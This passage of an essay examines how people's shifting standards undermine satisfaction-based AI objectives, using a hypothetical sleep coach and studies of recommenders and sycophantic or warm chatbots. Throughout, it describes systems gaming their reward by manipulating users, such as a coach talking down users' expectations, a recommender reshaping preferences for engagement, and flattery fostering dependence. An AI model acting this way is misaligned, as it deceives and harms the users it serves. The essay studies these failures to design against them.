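| Retraining on new ratings | Expects relief, but gives no credit for it | Treats the reduced amount as normal |

Side-by-side comparisons remove much of the difference between generations, as they do when a single rater's standards rise. Someone raised with five free evenings a week might rate a life with three at 5 and a life with four at 6. Someone raised with three might rate the same lives at 7 and 8, but both people would choose the life with four.

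This fails if the younger person has come to like three evenings best, because they will then choose three over four. It also requires that someone show the rater the better option. Raters usually compare responses that a current model wrote. If everyone involved in making those responses takes three evenings as normal, both responses may omit a fourth, and the data will then not show that raters prefer it.

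### Standards that deserved to go

Many old standards were bad, so forgetting them is not always the fault that the word "syndrome" implies. People once thought it normal to beat schoolchildren, and a husband may have been able to spend five evenings a week with his friends only because his wife spent none with hers. If later generations don't miss these arrangements, that may be moral progress, and a designer who treats every departure from the past as damage would be defending the old arrangements.

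Ecologists have the same difficulty in choosing what to restore. Soga and Gaston accept that there is no single correct baseline. They describe pine forests in north-central Arizona, which became much denser over a century because people kept fire out. Rural residents, who were used to dense forest, were less likely to support thinning it. The forest's more open past is not by itself a reason to thin it, so supporters of thinning need other arguments, such as the danger of severe fires.

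I would be a mistake, though, to treat forgetting a standard as if people had rejected it.

People who stopped beating schoolchildren knew the practice and argued against it. The daughter with one evening a week has not rejected five evenings in the same way, because she has never been able to compare the two. A record of the old standard would let her make that comparison and, if she still preferred one evening, reject the old standard knowingly. She would still judge it by her own generation's standards, and might find five evenings exhausting.

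### Where the norm stands in 2026

Surveys of young people can record a generation's standards for AI companionship. In November 2026, Gallup published a study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Almost half of Australian respondents with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, so even one age group has no single norm.

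These figures come from one survey of one age group, with no earlier round for comparison, so they don't show that any standard has shifted. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. They also warned against comparing ratings of AI companions with ratings of human friends, because people may expect different things from each.

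A record needs more than ratings of helpfulness. Gallup found that young people who scrolled online when lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. A system trained on whether something helped in the moment might treat scrolling and seeing a friend as equally good.

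An age gap within a single survey doesn't prove a generational shift either. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 20% of Americans under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 10% of all adults. The younger users may keep the habit for life or drop it as they get older. A new technology also doesn't necessarily reduce time with friends. Hales, in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, followed 653 teenagers for three years and found no link between early social media use and less time with friends.

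People who remember life without chatbots make up a smaller share of each new group of raters. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, in which nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. In 2036 these children will be 19 to 22, old enough to work as raters.

### Keeping a usable record

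Soga and Gaston note that most European biodiversity monitoring schemes began late in the 20th century, when human impact had already passed half its current level. Developers can still start monitoring AI at an earlier stage, and four kinds of record would help.

The cheapest way to measure how standards shift between generations is for a company to store each rating with its date, the full conversation, the instructions to raters, and the rater's age and experience with AI. Later raters can then score the old conversations. If raters in 2026 give a set of saved conversations an average of 7.2 and new raters in 2036 give the same set 5.9, the new raters are harsher by 1.3 points, because the conversations haven't changed. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how satisfied they were. The company would have to recruit similar people both times, because a difference in country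 or pay could be mistaken for a difference between generations.

With repeated cohort questions, researchers ask successive generations about the standard itself. In *Postponing Old Age*, Wettstein, Park and colleagues (2024) analyzed 25 years of answers to one such question, "At what age would you describe someone as old?", from 14,056 people in the German Ageing Survey. They found that people had come to place the start of old age later. Researchers studying friendship could ask for the minimum number of evenings a week with friends needed for a good life. The table shows three patterns that might appear in the answers over twenty years.

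| Aged 20 in 2026 | The same people, aged 40 in 2046 | Aged 20 in 2046 | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | The new generation has a lower standard |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Everyone's standard has fallen |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | People need fewer evenings as they age |

In the second pattern, researchers could also ask the forty-year-olds what they thought at twenty. If they answer 2, they have forgotten their old standard, and if they answer 3, they have knowingly changed their minds. The simplest explanation may still be wrong, because the second pattern would also appear if people's standards fell with age and the new generation happened to start lower. More rounds of the survey can't fully separate these explanations, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus their year of birth.

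Archived descriptions of ordinary life can preserve things that nobody thought to ask about, but historians have long known that archives record anomalies and leave out the normal. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares centuries of written records of extreme weather with natural evidence. The people who wrote those records appear to have judged severity by earlier events of the same kind. An archive for AI should therefore ask people to describe randomly chosen days, including the dull ones, and to give counts, because "two friends, three hours, no phones" will mean more to a reader in 2076 than "a quiet evening".

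Even good records may not change what people expect. Soga and Gaston found that giving people information about past environments often has a limited and short-lived effect, and they favour direct experience where possible. One of their examples is Zealandia, a 225-hectare sanctuary in Wellington where visitors can walk through land that its managers aim to return as closely as possible to its state before humans arrived.

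Communities without the system could do the same for AI. If a school or village chose to go without AI companions, researchers could ask its members the same questions as everyone else, and outsiders could stay for a month and report what they thought of life there. Such communities would be unusual, since the people who choose them probably value company more than most, and their habits would also change over the decades. Members would have to be free to change their minds. A company that withheld a useful medical assistant from a village to preserve a comparison would repeat, with real patients, the mistake of the old pain ratings.

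## Writing an objective that holds up when standards move

Suppose a company is designing a sleep and mood coach, an AI app that talks with poor sleepers each evening and reads their hours of sleep from a wristband. The obvious objective is users' morning rating of how rested they feel. The coach could raise that rating by helping someone sleep seven hours instead of six, or by telling them that six hours is plenty at their age. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward the extra sleep without rewarding the lower expectations.

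### Waiting for the outcome

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Companies would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding, where users can judge the result immediately. The proposal involves three choices that companies currently make by default in training.

| Choice | Usual training | Wellbeing mode |
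|---|---|---|
| When to measure | At the end of each reply | Days or weeks later, by clarity, regret and progress towards goals |
| Who counts | The current user | The user, with limits on harm to others and checks on which groups get agreement or challenge |
| How to behave | Comply unless a safety rule intervenes | Take the role the user picks, give reasons for disagreeing, and let the user overrule |

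The user could pick a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes with voluntary follow-ups, which companies would use for evaluation first and for training only after validating them. For studies of whole groups, they recommend existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate how much they agree with five statements about their lives, and the PERMA Profiler, which also covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

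A user's answer to a follow-up question arrives after dozens of conversations and doesn't show which of them helped, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. The least demanding remedy is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement, though researchers still have to check that these features predict later outcomes. The most demanding is to compare the outcomes of whole series of conversations. A company could also train a model to predict the outcome from the conversations so far.

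Suppose the follow-up asks users to rate their progress from 0 to 10, and the model predicts a 5.0 before the coach says anything, 5.4 after the first conversation and 5.1 after the second. After the third, the user answers 6.0. The company can reward each conversation by the change in this number, which gives +0.4, −0.3 and +0.9. These add up to 1.0, the user's answer minus the opening prediction. The coach can't affect the opening prediction, so over the whole series it gains only by raising the user's answer. Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique, called potential-based shaping, helps assign credit for a goal but not choose one.

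Adaptation can still undermine an objective based on follow-ups. Anderson and colleagues cite habituation as a reason to distrust momentary boosts, but people also habituate between a conversation and its follow-up. A user who has slept an extra hour every night for a year may take it for granted and report the same life satisfaction as before, so the objective doesn't reward the coach for the improvement. A user whom the coach has taught to expect little may report no regrets. Follow-ups do identify advice that feels good and turns out badly, but they share the weakness of the final-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues described in 2024, because the system may have changed the standards of the person answering.

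### When measures disagree

Getting used to short sleep can change how rested someone says they feel, but it doesn't change how many hours they slept. The company could therefore combine reports of feeling rested with behaviour, such as daytime naps, and conditions, such as hours asleep. Adding these into one score is risky because a coach could raise the score by making people more satisfied with less sleep. If one rating point counts as much as one hour, a coach gains 1.5 points when it gets someone to sleep half an hour less but rate their rest two points higher.

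Counting only the smaller of the two changes would prevent this, because the coach would then score −0.5. But the coach would score 0 for a user who gained an hour of sleep and got used to it, so adaptation would again erase a real improvement. A better rule keeps the credit for extra sleep when the rating drifts back, but never lets a higher rating offset lost sleep.

| Hours asleep | Rested rating | Possible explanation | Company's response |
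|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The coach helped | Credit the extra sleep |
| Up | Back at its starting level | The user adapted or now grades more strictly | Credit the extra sleep, and ask how rested they remember feeling before |
| Up | Below its starting level | The coach has made the user anxious about sleep | Withhold credit and ask the user |
| Down | Up | The user expects less, or is glad of the trade | Withhold credit and ask the user |

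Measurements of conditions can mislead too. A wristband may count lying still as sleep, so a coach could score well by keeping people in bed. The company has no such device for mood, so it depends on what people report.

The last row of the table raises the problem of paternalism. Someone may sleep less because they have fallen in love or started an evening course, and may know exactly what they are giving up. If the company discounts their contentment, it overrides their judgment. To limit the harm, it can withhold credit from the coach without having the coach tell users they are wrong. But a coach trained to increase sleep may still learn to nag contented people. If the company instead leaves contented people out of the score, a coach that fails to help someone sleep more can raise its score by persuading them to lower their aims.

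Whoever the company chooses to count, at least one of the two incentives remains, so it also needs a rule of conduct. For example, the coach could mention a dropped aim once, then raise it again only if the user asks. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism similarly, arguing that users should choose the mode, hear reasons based on their own goals, and be able to leave. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want companies to audit those as well.

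### Removing the reward for changing standards

Another approach leaves the user's rating in the objective but stops the system from gaining by changing the user's standards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples, and a user's expectations probably qualify too. The paper's method doesn't require the designer to decide which expectations are good.

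The designer first draws a diagram with arrows from the system's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. The system can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to the reward. The designer then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, while everything else responds to the real action.

Suppose a user expects seven hours of sleep and gets six, and their satisfaction is the hours they get minus the hours they expect. The path-specific score uses the seven hours they would still expect without the coach.

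| Coach's action | Hours asleep | Hours expected | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 6 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Says six hours is plenty | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Helps the user sleep longer | 7.5 | 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| The same help, after the user adapts | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The coach no longer gains by talking down the user's expectations, and a lasting improvement keeps its value after the user gets used to it. The designer still has to choose the default, which is another choice of baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a system the designer trusts, using a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, or freezing that part at its current value. Freezing is easiest, but it works well only if people would have changed little anyway.

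In one of their tests, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. If a random slip makes it push the person in anyway, it then takes the short path, because it bases its next decision on the current situation. A coach that accidentally lowered someone's expectations could benefit from the lower level in the same way.

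Accidents of this kind happened in their other experiment, a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, which makes them like it more, whether or not the system is rewarded for that. Similarly, a coach that comforts an anxious user every night might lower the user's standards without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only where such side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove.

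The score is also hard to calculate. No experiment can show what a user would have expected without the coach if they had still slept as they did with it. Over more than one step, the company needs a model of the user or further assumptions, and any errors in them carry over into the score.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, target the change itself, whether or not the system has an incentive to cause it. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then judge each recommendation by three sets of preferences:

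score = E(current) + ν₁ × E(initial) + ν₂ × E(natural)

E is the engagement the recommended items would get from someone with those preferences. The initial preferences are those the user started with, and the natural ones are those they would have developed with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much these two count. In simulations with equal weights, the four main systems scored as follows (the sums are slightly off because of rounding).

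| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving users to preferences under which they behaved more predictably. What it showed them was worth almost nothing by their original preferences. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. The penalized system's higher sum is unsurprising, because the system trained on that sum.

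The penalty still worked when the system trained only on users simulated by a model trained on past choices. The system scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 for a system trained the same way without the penalty. This result is more useful because it means a company could try the method without direct access to anyone's preferences. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they caution that real people's preferences change in more complex ways.

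For a coach, the main problem is that the penalty also applies to changes people want. Someone may sign up because they can't stop watching television until two in the morning. A coach that cures them of this has failed when judged by the preferences they started with. The company could exempt changes that users ask for, as long as it records the request before the coach can influence it.

### Stopping at good enough

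The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. AI researchers now write objectives that maximize one thing while keeping others above a minimum:

maximize A(π), subject to B(π) ≥ b

Here π is the system's policy, A is the main aim, B is another measure and b is its floor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version with a separate reward model for each measure. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies floors directly to people's choices between pairs of responses. Small language models trained this way did better on all the objectives taken together than models trained with rival methods.

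*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies floors while a model is writing, without retraining it. The method scores each candidate for the next piece of text on the main aim plus a weighted amount for each other measure. The weight falls to zero once a measure is comfortably above its floor, so raising it further doesn't improve the candidate's score. To find a floor for harmlessness, the researchers had GPT-4 judge responses that a reward model had scored from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless. With a harmlessness floor in place, the method beat the leading alternative by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful.

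If raters become stricter and the company retrains the reward model on their judgments, a floor of −12 may stand for a different level of harm than before. A floor on how rested users feel has a similar weakness. Suppose the coach must keep users' ratings at 6 out of 10 or above. People who get used to good sleep may start to rate themselves below 6, and the coach must then improve their sleep again or persuade them to expect less.

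A floor on hours of sleep keeps its meaning as long as nobody moves it. If the company resets it every year from its users' current average, the floor, like the fishery ministry's limit, can fall as users sleep less.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) have the agent aim for a range of acceptable results instead of maximizing anything. The user specifies this range, called an aspiration set, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. For the coach, the set might be an average of 7 to 8.5 hours asleep, a rested rating of at least 6, and no more than 15 minutes a day in the app.

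The agent first works out a set of average results that it can achieve. It then chooses among its actions with suitable probabilities and sets a target for each possible next situation, so that the overall averages stay within the original range. If that range overlaps with the achievable set, the algorithm guarantees that the averages will fall within the range. Several courses of action usually meet the target, so the designer can add a preference for cautious ones. Dima and colleagues want to avoid the extreme and unintended actions that maximizing can produce. They contrast their agent with quantilizers, which pick at random from the top few percent of actions ranked by expected reward.

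Their guarantee requires a complete model of the environment, which no company has for its users. It also applies only to averages, so nights of 4 and 11 hours would satisfy the coach's sleep target. An agent that stops at good enough can still reach its target by manipulation, because a user who says 6 after coming to expect less counts the same as one who says 6 after sleeping well.

### Serving a person's aims or a role's norms

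Some researchers would give up on optimizing wellbeing or preferences for a general assistant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from deeper values, and that these preferences change through learning, reflection and adaptation to what is available. When someone has only learned something new, an assistant can aim at what they would want with better information. This doesn't help when hardship or addiction has changed what they want, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Serving current preferences risks manipulation, and averaging across a person's past and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set.

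Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. They think reward models still suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them decide without pretending to know which option is best. It lets their values change through reflection or exploration but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests.

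Adaptation does less damage to a rule of conduct than to a satisfaction score. If a sleep coach should tell people how much sleep adults need, it should do so even when they are content with five hours. People's stated aims are more vulnerable to adaptation. Someone who has slept badly for ten years may ask only for help getting through the day. A coach that served only that aim would leave them sleeping badly, so it should also mention that treatment might help them sleep longer.

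Satisfaction can also get back into the system through training, because companies usually use human ratings to teach a model what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of ratings but treat them as data about norms. A rater who marks a reply as harmless is applying a standard rather than reporting how pleased they are.

That fairly describes a rater with written criteria, but not a user who gives a thumbs-up because a reply was comforting. Even careful raters judge an assistant partly by comparing it with others they know, so raters used to constant praise might mark down a frank coach as rude. The company can reduce this effect by asking raters about specific conduct. The answer to "Did the coach say that most adults need at least seven hours?" depends less on a rater's expectations than the answer to "Was this a good reply?"

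In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) proposes a more ambitious role for AI, supporting people in pursuing their own growth. He illustrates the problem with a simulated world in which an agent looks for places that meet its needs, from shelter up to self-actualization. Some places attract the agent strongly but satisfy its need to belong only slowly, as scrolling through a feed might, so the agent can spend more time there while its needs go unmet. The model relies on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which Lehman doesn't present as literally true. An AI with this aim would need some theory of human needs, which its users might not share.

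### What AI companies say they aim for

Two leading companies have published policies that put long-term benefit above momentary approval. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and it introduced break reminders during long sessions. It also said that if someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through without giving the answer.

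OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This would be a poor measure for a sleep coach, because users who now sleep well have little reason to open the app, and those who have come to depend on it open it every night. The policy also gives no time horizon or comparison group for long-term usefulness.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. They reject the idea that being helpful means pleasing the user. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's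 new constitution*, adds that Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

If a user is content with six hours of sleep, the reply that best serves their flourishing may differ from the one that best respects their autonomy, and the model has to balance the two. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than one following fixed rules. A company that trained its coach on similar principles would still need to measure outcomes to find out whether the coach was striking the right balance.

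### A specification for the sleep and mood coach

The following sheet combines several of these approaches. Raters use rules of conduct to train the coach's replies, and the company uses long-term outcomes to decide which version of the coach to keep. Morning ratings aren't used in training. The numbers are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
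| Aim | Each user chooses one at sign-up, such as falling asleep sooner. The company records it with two weeks of sleep and mood data from before the first conversation. |
| Measure | For sleep, average hours from the wristband, checked against a diary. For mood, answers to "How do you feel right now?" at random times for a week. Users also rate their sleep now and as they remember it at sign-up. |
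| Disagreement | Extra sleep keeps its credit if satisfaction returns to its starting level. Higher satisfaction never offsets lost sleep. If sleep improves but mood falls below its starting level, a member of staff contacts the user. |
| Horizon | 3 and 12 months after sign-up, including people who have stopped using the app. |
| Comparison group | 400 randomly chosen applicants who get a wristband, a diary and standard written advice for a year, and then the coach. The same floor protects them. |
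| Floor | If a user averages under 6 hours for four weeks, or a standard questionnaire suggests depression, the coach recommends a doctor and offers a call with a person. Any sign of suicidal thoughts triggers crisis support at once. |
| Conduct | The coach gives accurate information about sleep needs before helping anyone accept less. It raises a dropped aim once, and then only if the user asks. |
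| Who may change it | Users can change their own aim at any time, and the coach follows the new one immediately. Only an independent panel of clinicians and users can change the measures, horizon, comparison group, floor or conduct rules. It publishes its reasons, and the company reports results under the old version for five more years. |

If people's average sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, a study that ends with 250 people in each group would usually detect a 15-minute difference, so starting with 400 in each leaves room for dropouts.

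Suppose the coach's users and the comparison group both average 6.2 hours of sleep at sign-up. A year later, the coach's users average 7.0 hours and the comparison group averages 6.4. The company credits the coach with 0.6 hours, even if both groups are equally satisfied with their sleep. If a different version leaves its users at 6.1 hours but much more satisfied, it scores −0.3 hours. Those users may have good reasons to be content, and the coach should leave them alone, but the company can't count their contentment as better sleep.

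## Checking whether a system exploits or entrenches adaptation

A year after launch, most users of the sleep coach say they are satisfied. They may be sleeping better, or they may have learned to expect less. Some may be satisfied because they enjoy the evening chat, even if they sleep badly.

A system exploits adaptation when it benefits from shifts in people's standards. A coach would do this if it lowered users' expectations before an ordinary night, or kept adding features that please people for only two weeks. A system entrenches adaptation when it keeps people content with a worse state than they could have, as the laundry worker's assistant did.

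Exploitation depends on standards that keep moving, so it tends to appear as ratings that jump and then fade, or as people who use the system more often but enjoy it less. Under entrenchment, ratings can stay high and steady for years, so the evidence is in people's circumstances and in what they have stopped looking for. The table describes three imaginary versions of the coach after a year.

| Measure | Coach that helps | Coach that exploits | Coach that entrenches |
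|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, compared with similar people who have no coach | 0.6 hours more | The same | 0.3 hours less |
| Satisfaction with sleep | Rises, then drifts back | Jumps with each new feature, then falls | Rises and stays high |
| Enjoyment of the evening chat | Drifts down | Falls | Steady |
| Wish to open the app | Falls as sleep improves | Rises | Steady |
| Seeking other help, such as a doctor | Falls, because users sleep well | Little change | Falls, although users sleep badly |

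Even the helpful coach loses some of its appeal, and the coach that entrenches has the best satisfaction ratings of the three.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The best template for an audit is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which reports trials that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran in Britain in spring 2025. They studied the effects of talking every weekday to an AI that tries to befriend the user. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The vector is a set of numbers that can be added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and express interest in a relationship with the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal.

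The trials used five steering strengths, from −1 for the coldest to +1 for the warmest. They used steering rather than the simpler method of instructing the model to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models, at slightly stronger settings than the trials used, shifted by less than 0.25 points.

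In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a strength, a type of topic (emotional matters or British politics), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and were due to answer a follow-up survey after a month without the AI.

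The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones in the main trial. Scales run from 0 to 100 unless the table gives standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Warmer minus colder | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 on average | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Stable |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Declined with the warmer models |
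| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with the warmer models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with the warmer models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared in the same way |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, no clear difference | Compared in the same way |

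Ratings of how engaging the warmer models were fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. The gap therefore closed by 0.36 points a session:

gap at session n = 11 − 0.36 × (n − 1)

This gives an advantage of about 4 points at session 20 and zero near session 32, about two and a half weeks after the trial ended. A company that tested only the first session would see an 11-point advantage, about one and a half times the month's average and nearly three times the advantage at the end.

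The trial did not test whether the lines stay straight, and adaptation often slows over time. If the gap instead shrank by about 5% each session, it would also fall from 11 points to about 4 by session 20, but the warmer models would still be about 2 points ahead at session 32.

More than half of the narrowing came from rising ratings of the colder models. A company that followed only the users of its friendly product would miss this rise. The reference-point model predicts it, because people in that model get used to whatever level they receive. Stricter grading is a less likely explanation, because it would have lowered ratings of the colder models too.

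### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people rated the AI. They measured wanting by how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over, which they call separation distress. This distress rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. The end of any pleasant routine might cause a similar rise, so it is weaker evidence of a growing need than the 6-point difference between warmer and colder models.

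After the last session, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them choose whether to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Of these people, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as those of people in another trial who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness. On average, the warmer models did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

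The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%, while 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency.

Roughly 25% of people with a warmer model showed this pattern, compared with 21% of those with a colder one. The warmer models therefore produced one extra case for every 23 people, and most people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it anyway. The difference was larger, at one extra case for every 11 people, between those who discussed emotional matters with a warmer model and those who discussed politics with a colder one. The sorting used only the direction of change, so a small drop in liking counted as much as a large one.

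None of this brought a measurable gain in health. For emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing), the estimate was precise enough to make a benefit of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended it 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. But that comparison was not randomized either, and the trials had no group that never used the AI.

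The moderately warm setting, +0.5, scored highest for both appeal and attachment, while the warmest setting put some people off. The researchers scored 100 models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28.

The AI in these trials did not exploit anyone's adaptation, because each person's model kept the same degree of warmth and was not trained on the ratings. But a company that trained a model on ratings of first conversations would select for a quality whose effect wears off.

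### Whether an AI changes what people expect of friends

An AI can also change the standard by which people judge each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. They asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

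The researchers attribute the effect on social satisfaction to people comparing their friends with the AI. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives. With the flattering AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect. If they are right, the flattering AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends, which is another way a system can benefit from a shifting reference point.

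In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just had one conversation with the flattering AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt less need to discuss it further.

The effect on social satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The explanation by comparison rests on correlations between answers from the same people. The group without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones, so the result doesn't show whether the neutral AI also changed how people felt about their friends.

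The two trials also differ on whether people felt more understood over time. In the American trial, the feeling grew slightly over three weeks with both the flattering and the neutral AI, whereas in the British trial it declined over four. The trials used different models and topics, and the American one measured the feeling after every conversation rather than once a week. An auditor therefore can't assume that the feeling will grow or that it will decline with a new product.

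### Evidence about short-term approval

Most other studies measure what people do or approve of after one conversation, which is relevant to how companies train AI systems but reveals little about adaptation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) at least followed up with participants two to three weeks later. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. At follow-up, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group.

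The advice group gained no extra wellbeing from following the advice. They felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported larger gains than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. A company that counted followed advice as proof of benefit would have been wrong here.

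The hobby group's brief lift in wellbeing also disappeared, but that isn't hedonic adaptation, because a 20-minute chat doesn't lastingly change anyone's circumstances. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so Luettgau and colleagues can't say how people would have fared without one.

The effects of flattery are clearer. In the live experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, people it endorsed felt about 1 point more in the right than those it criticised, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again.

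These results are about approval. The "dependence" in the title is a stated intention to return, and the experiment didn't check whether people returned. The other AI disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may come from being told off. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that an AI-written reply came from a human. People trusted the reply more when they thought it was human, but flattery changed their judgement about as much either way, so labelling replies as AI-written may not protect users.

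Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got more thumbs-ups than average.

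Approval was below average in conversations with signs that users had already acted or made judgements against their own values. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, including one who wrote "it wasn't me". This fits a pattern in which users approve at first and regret it later, but Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same people. People who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't.

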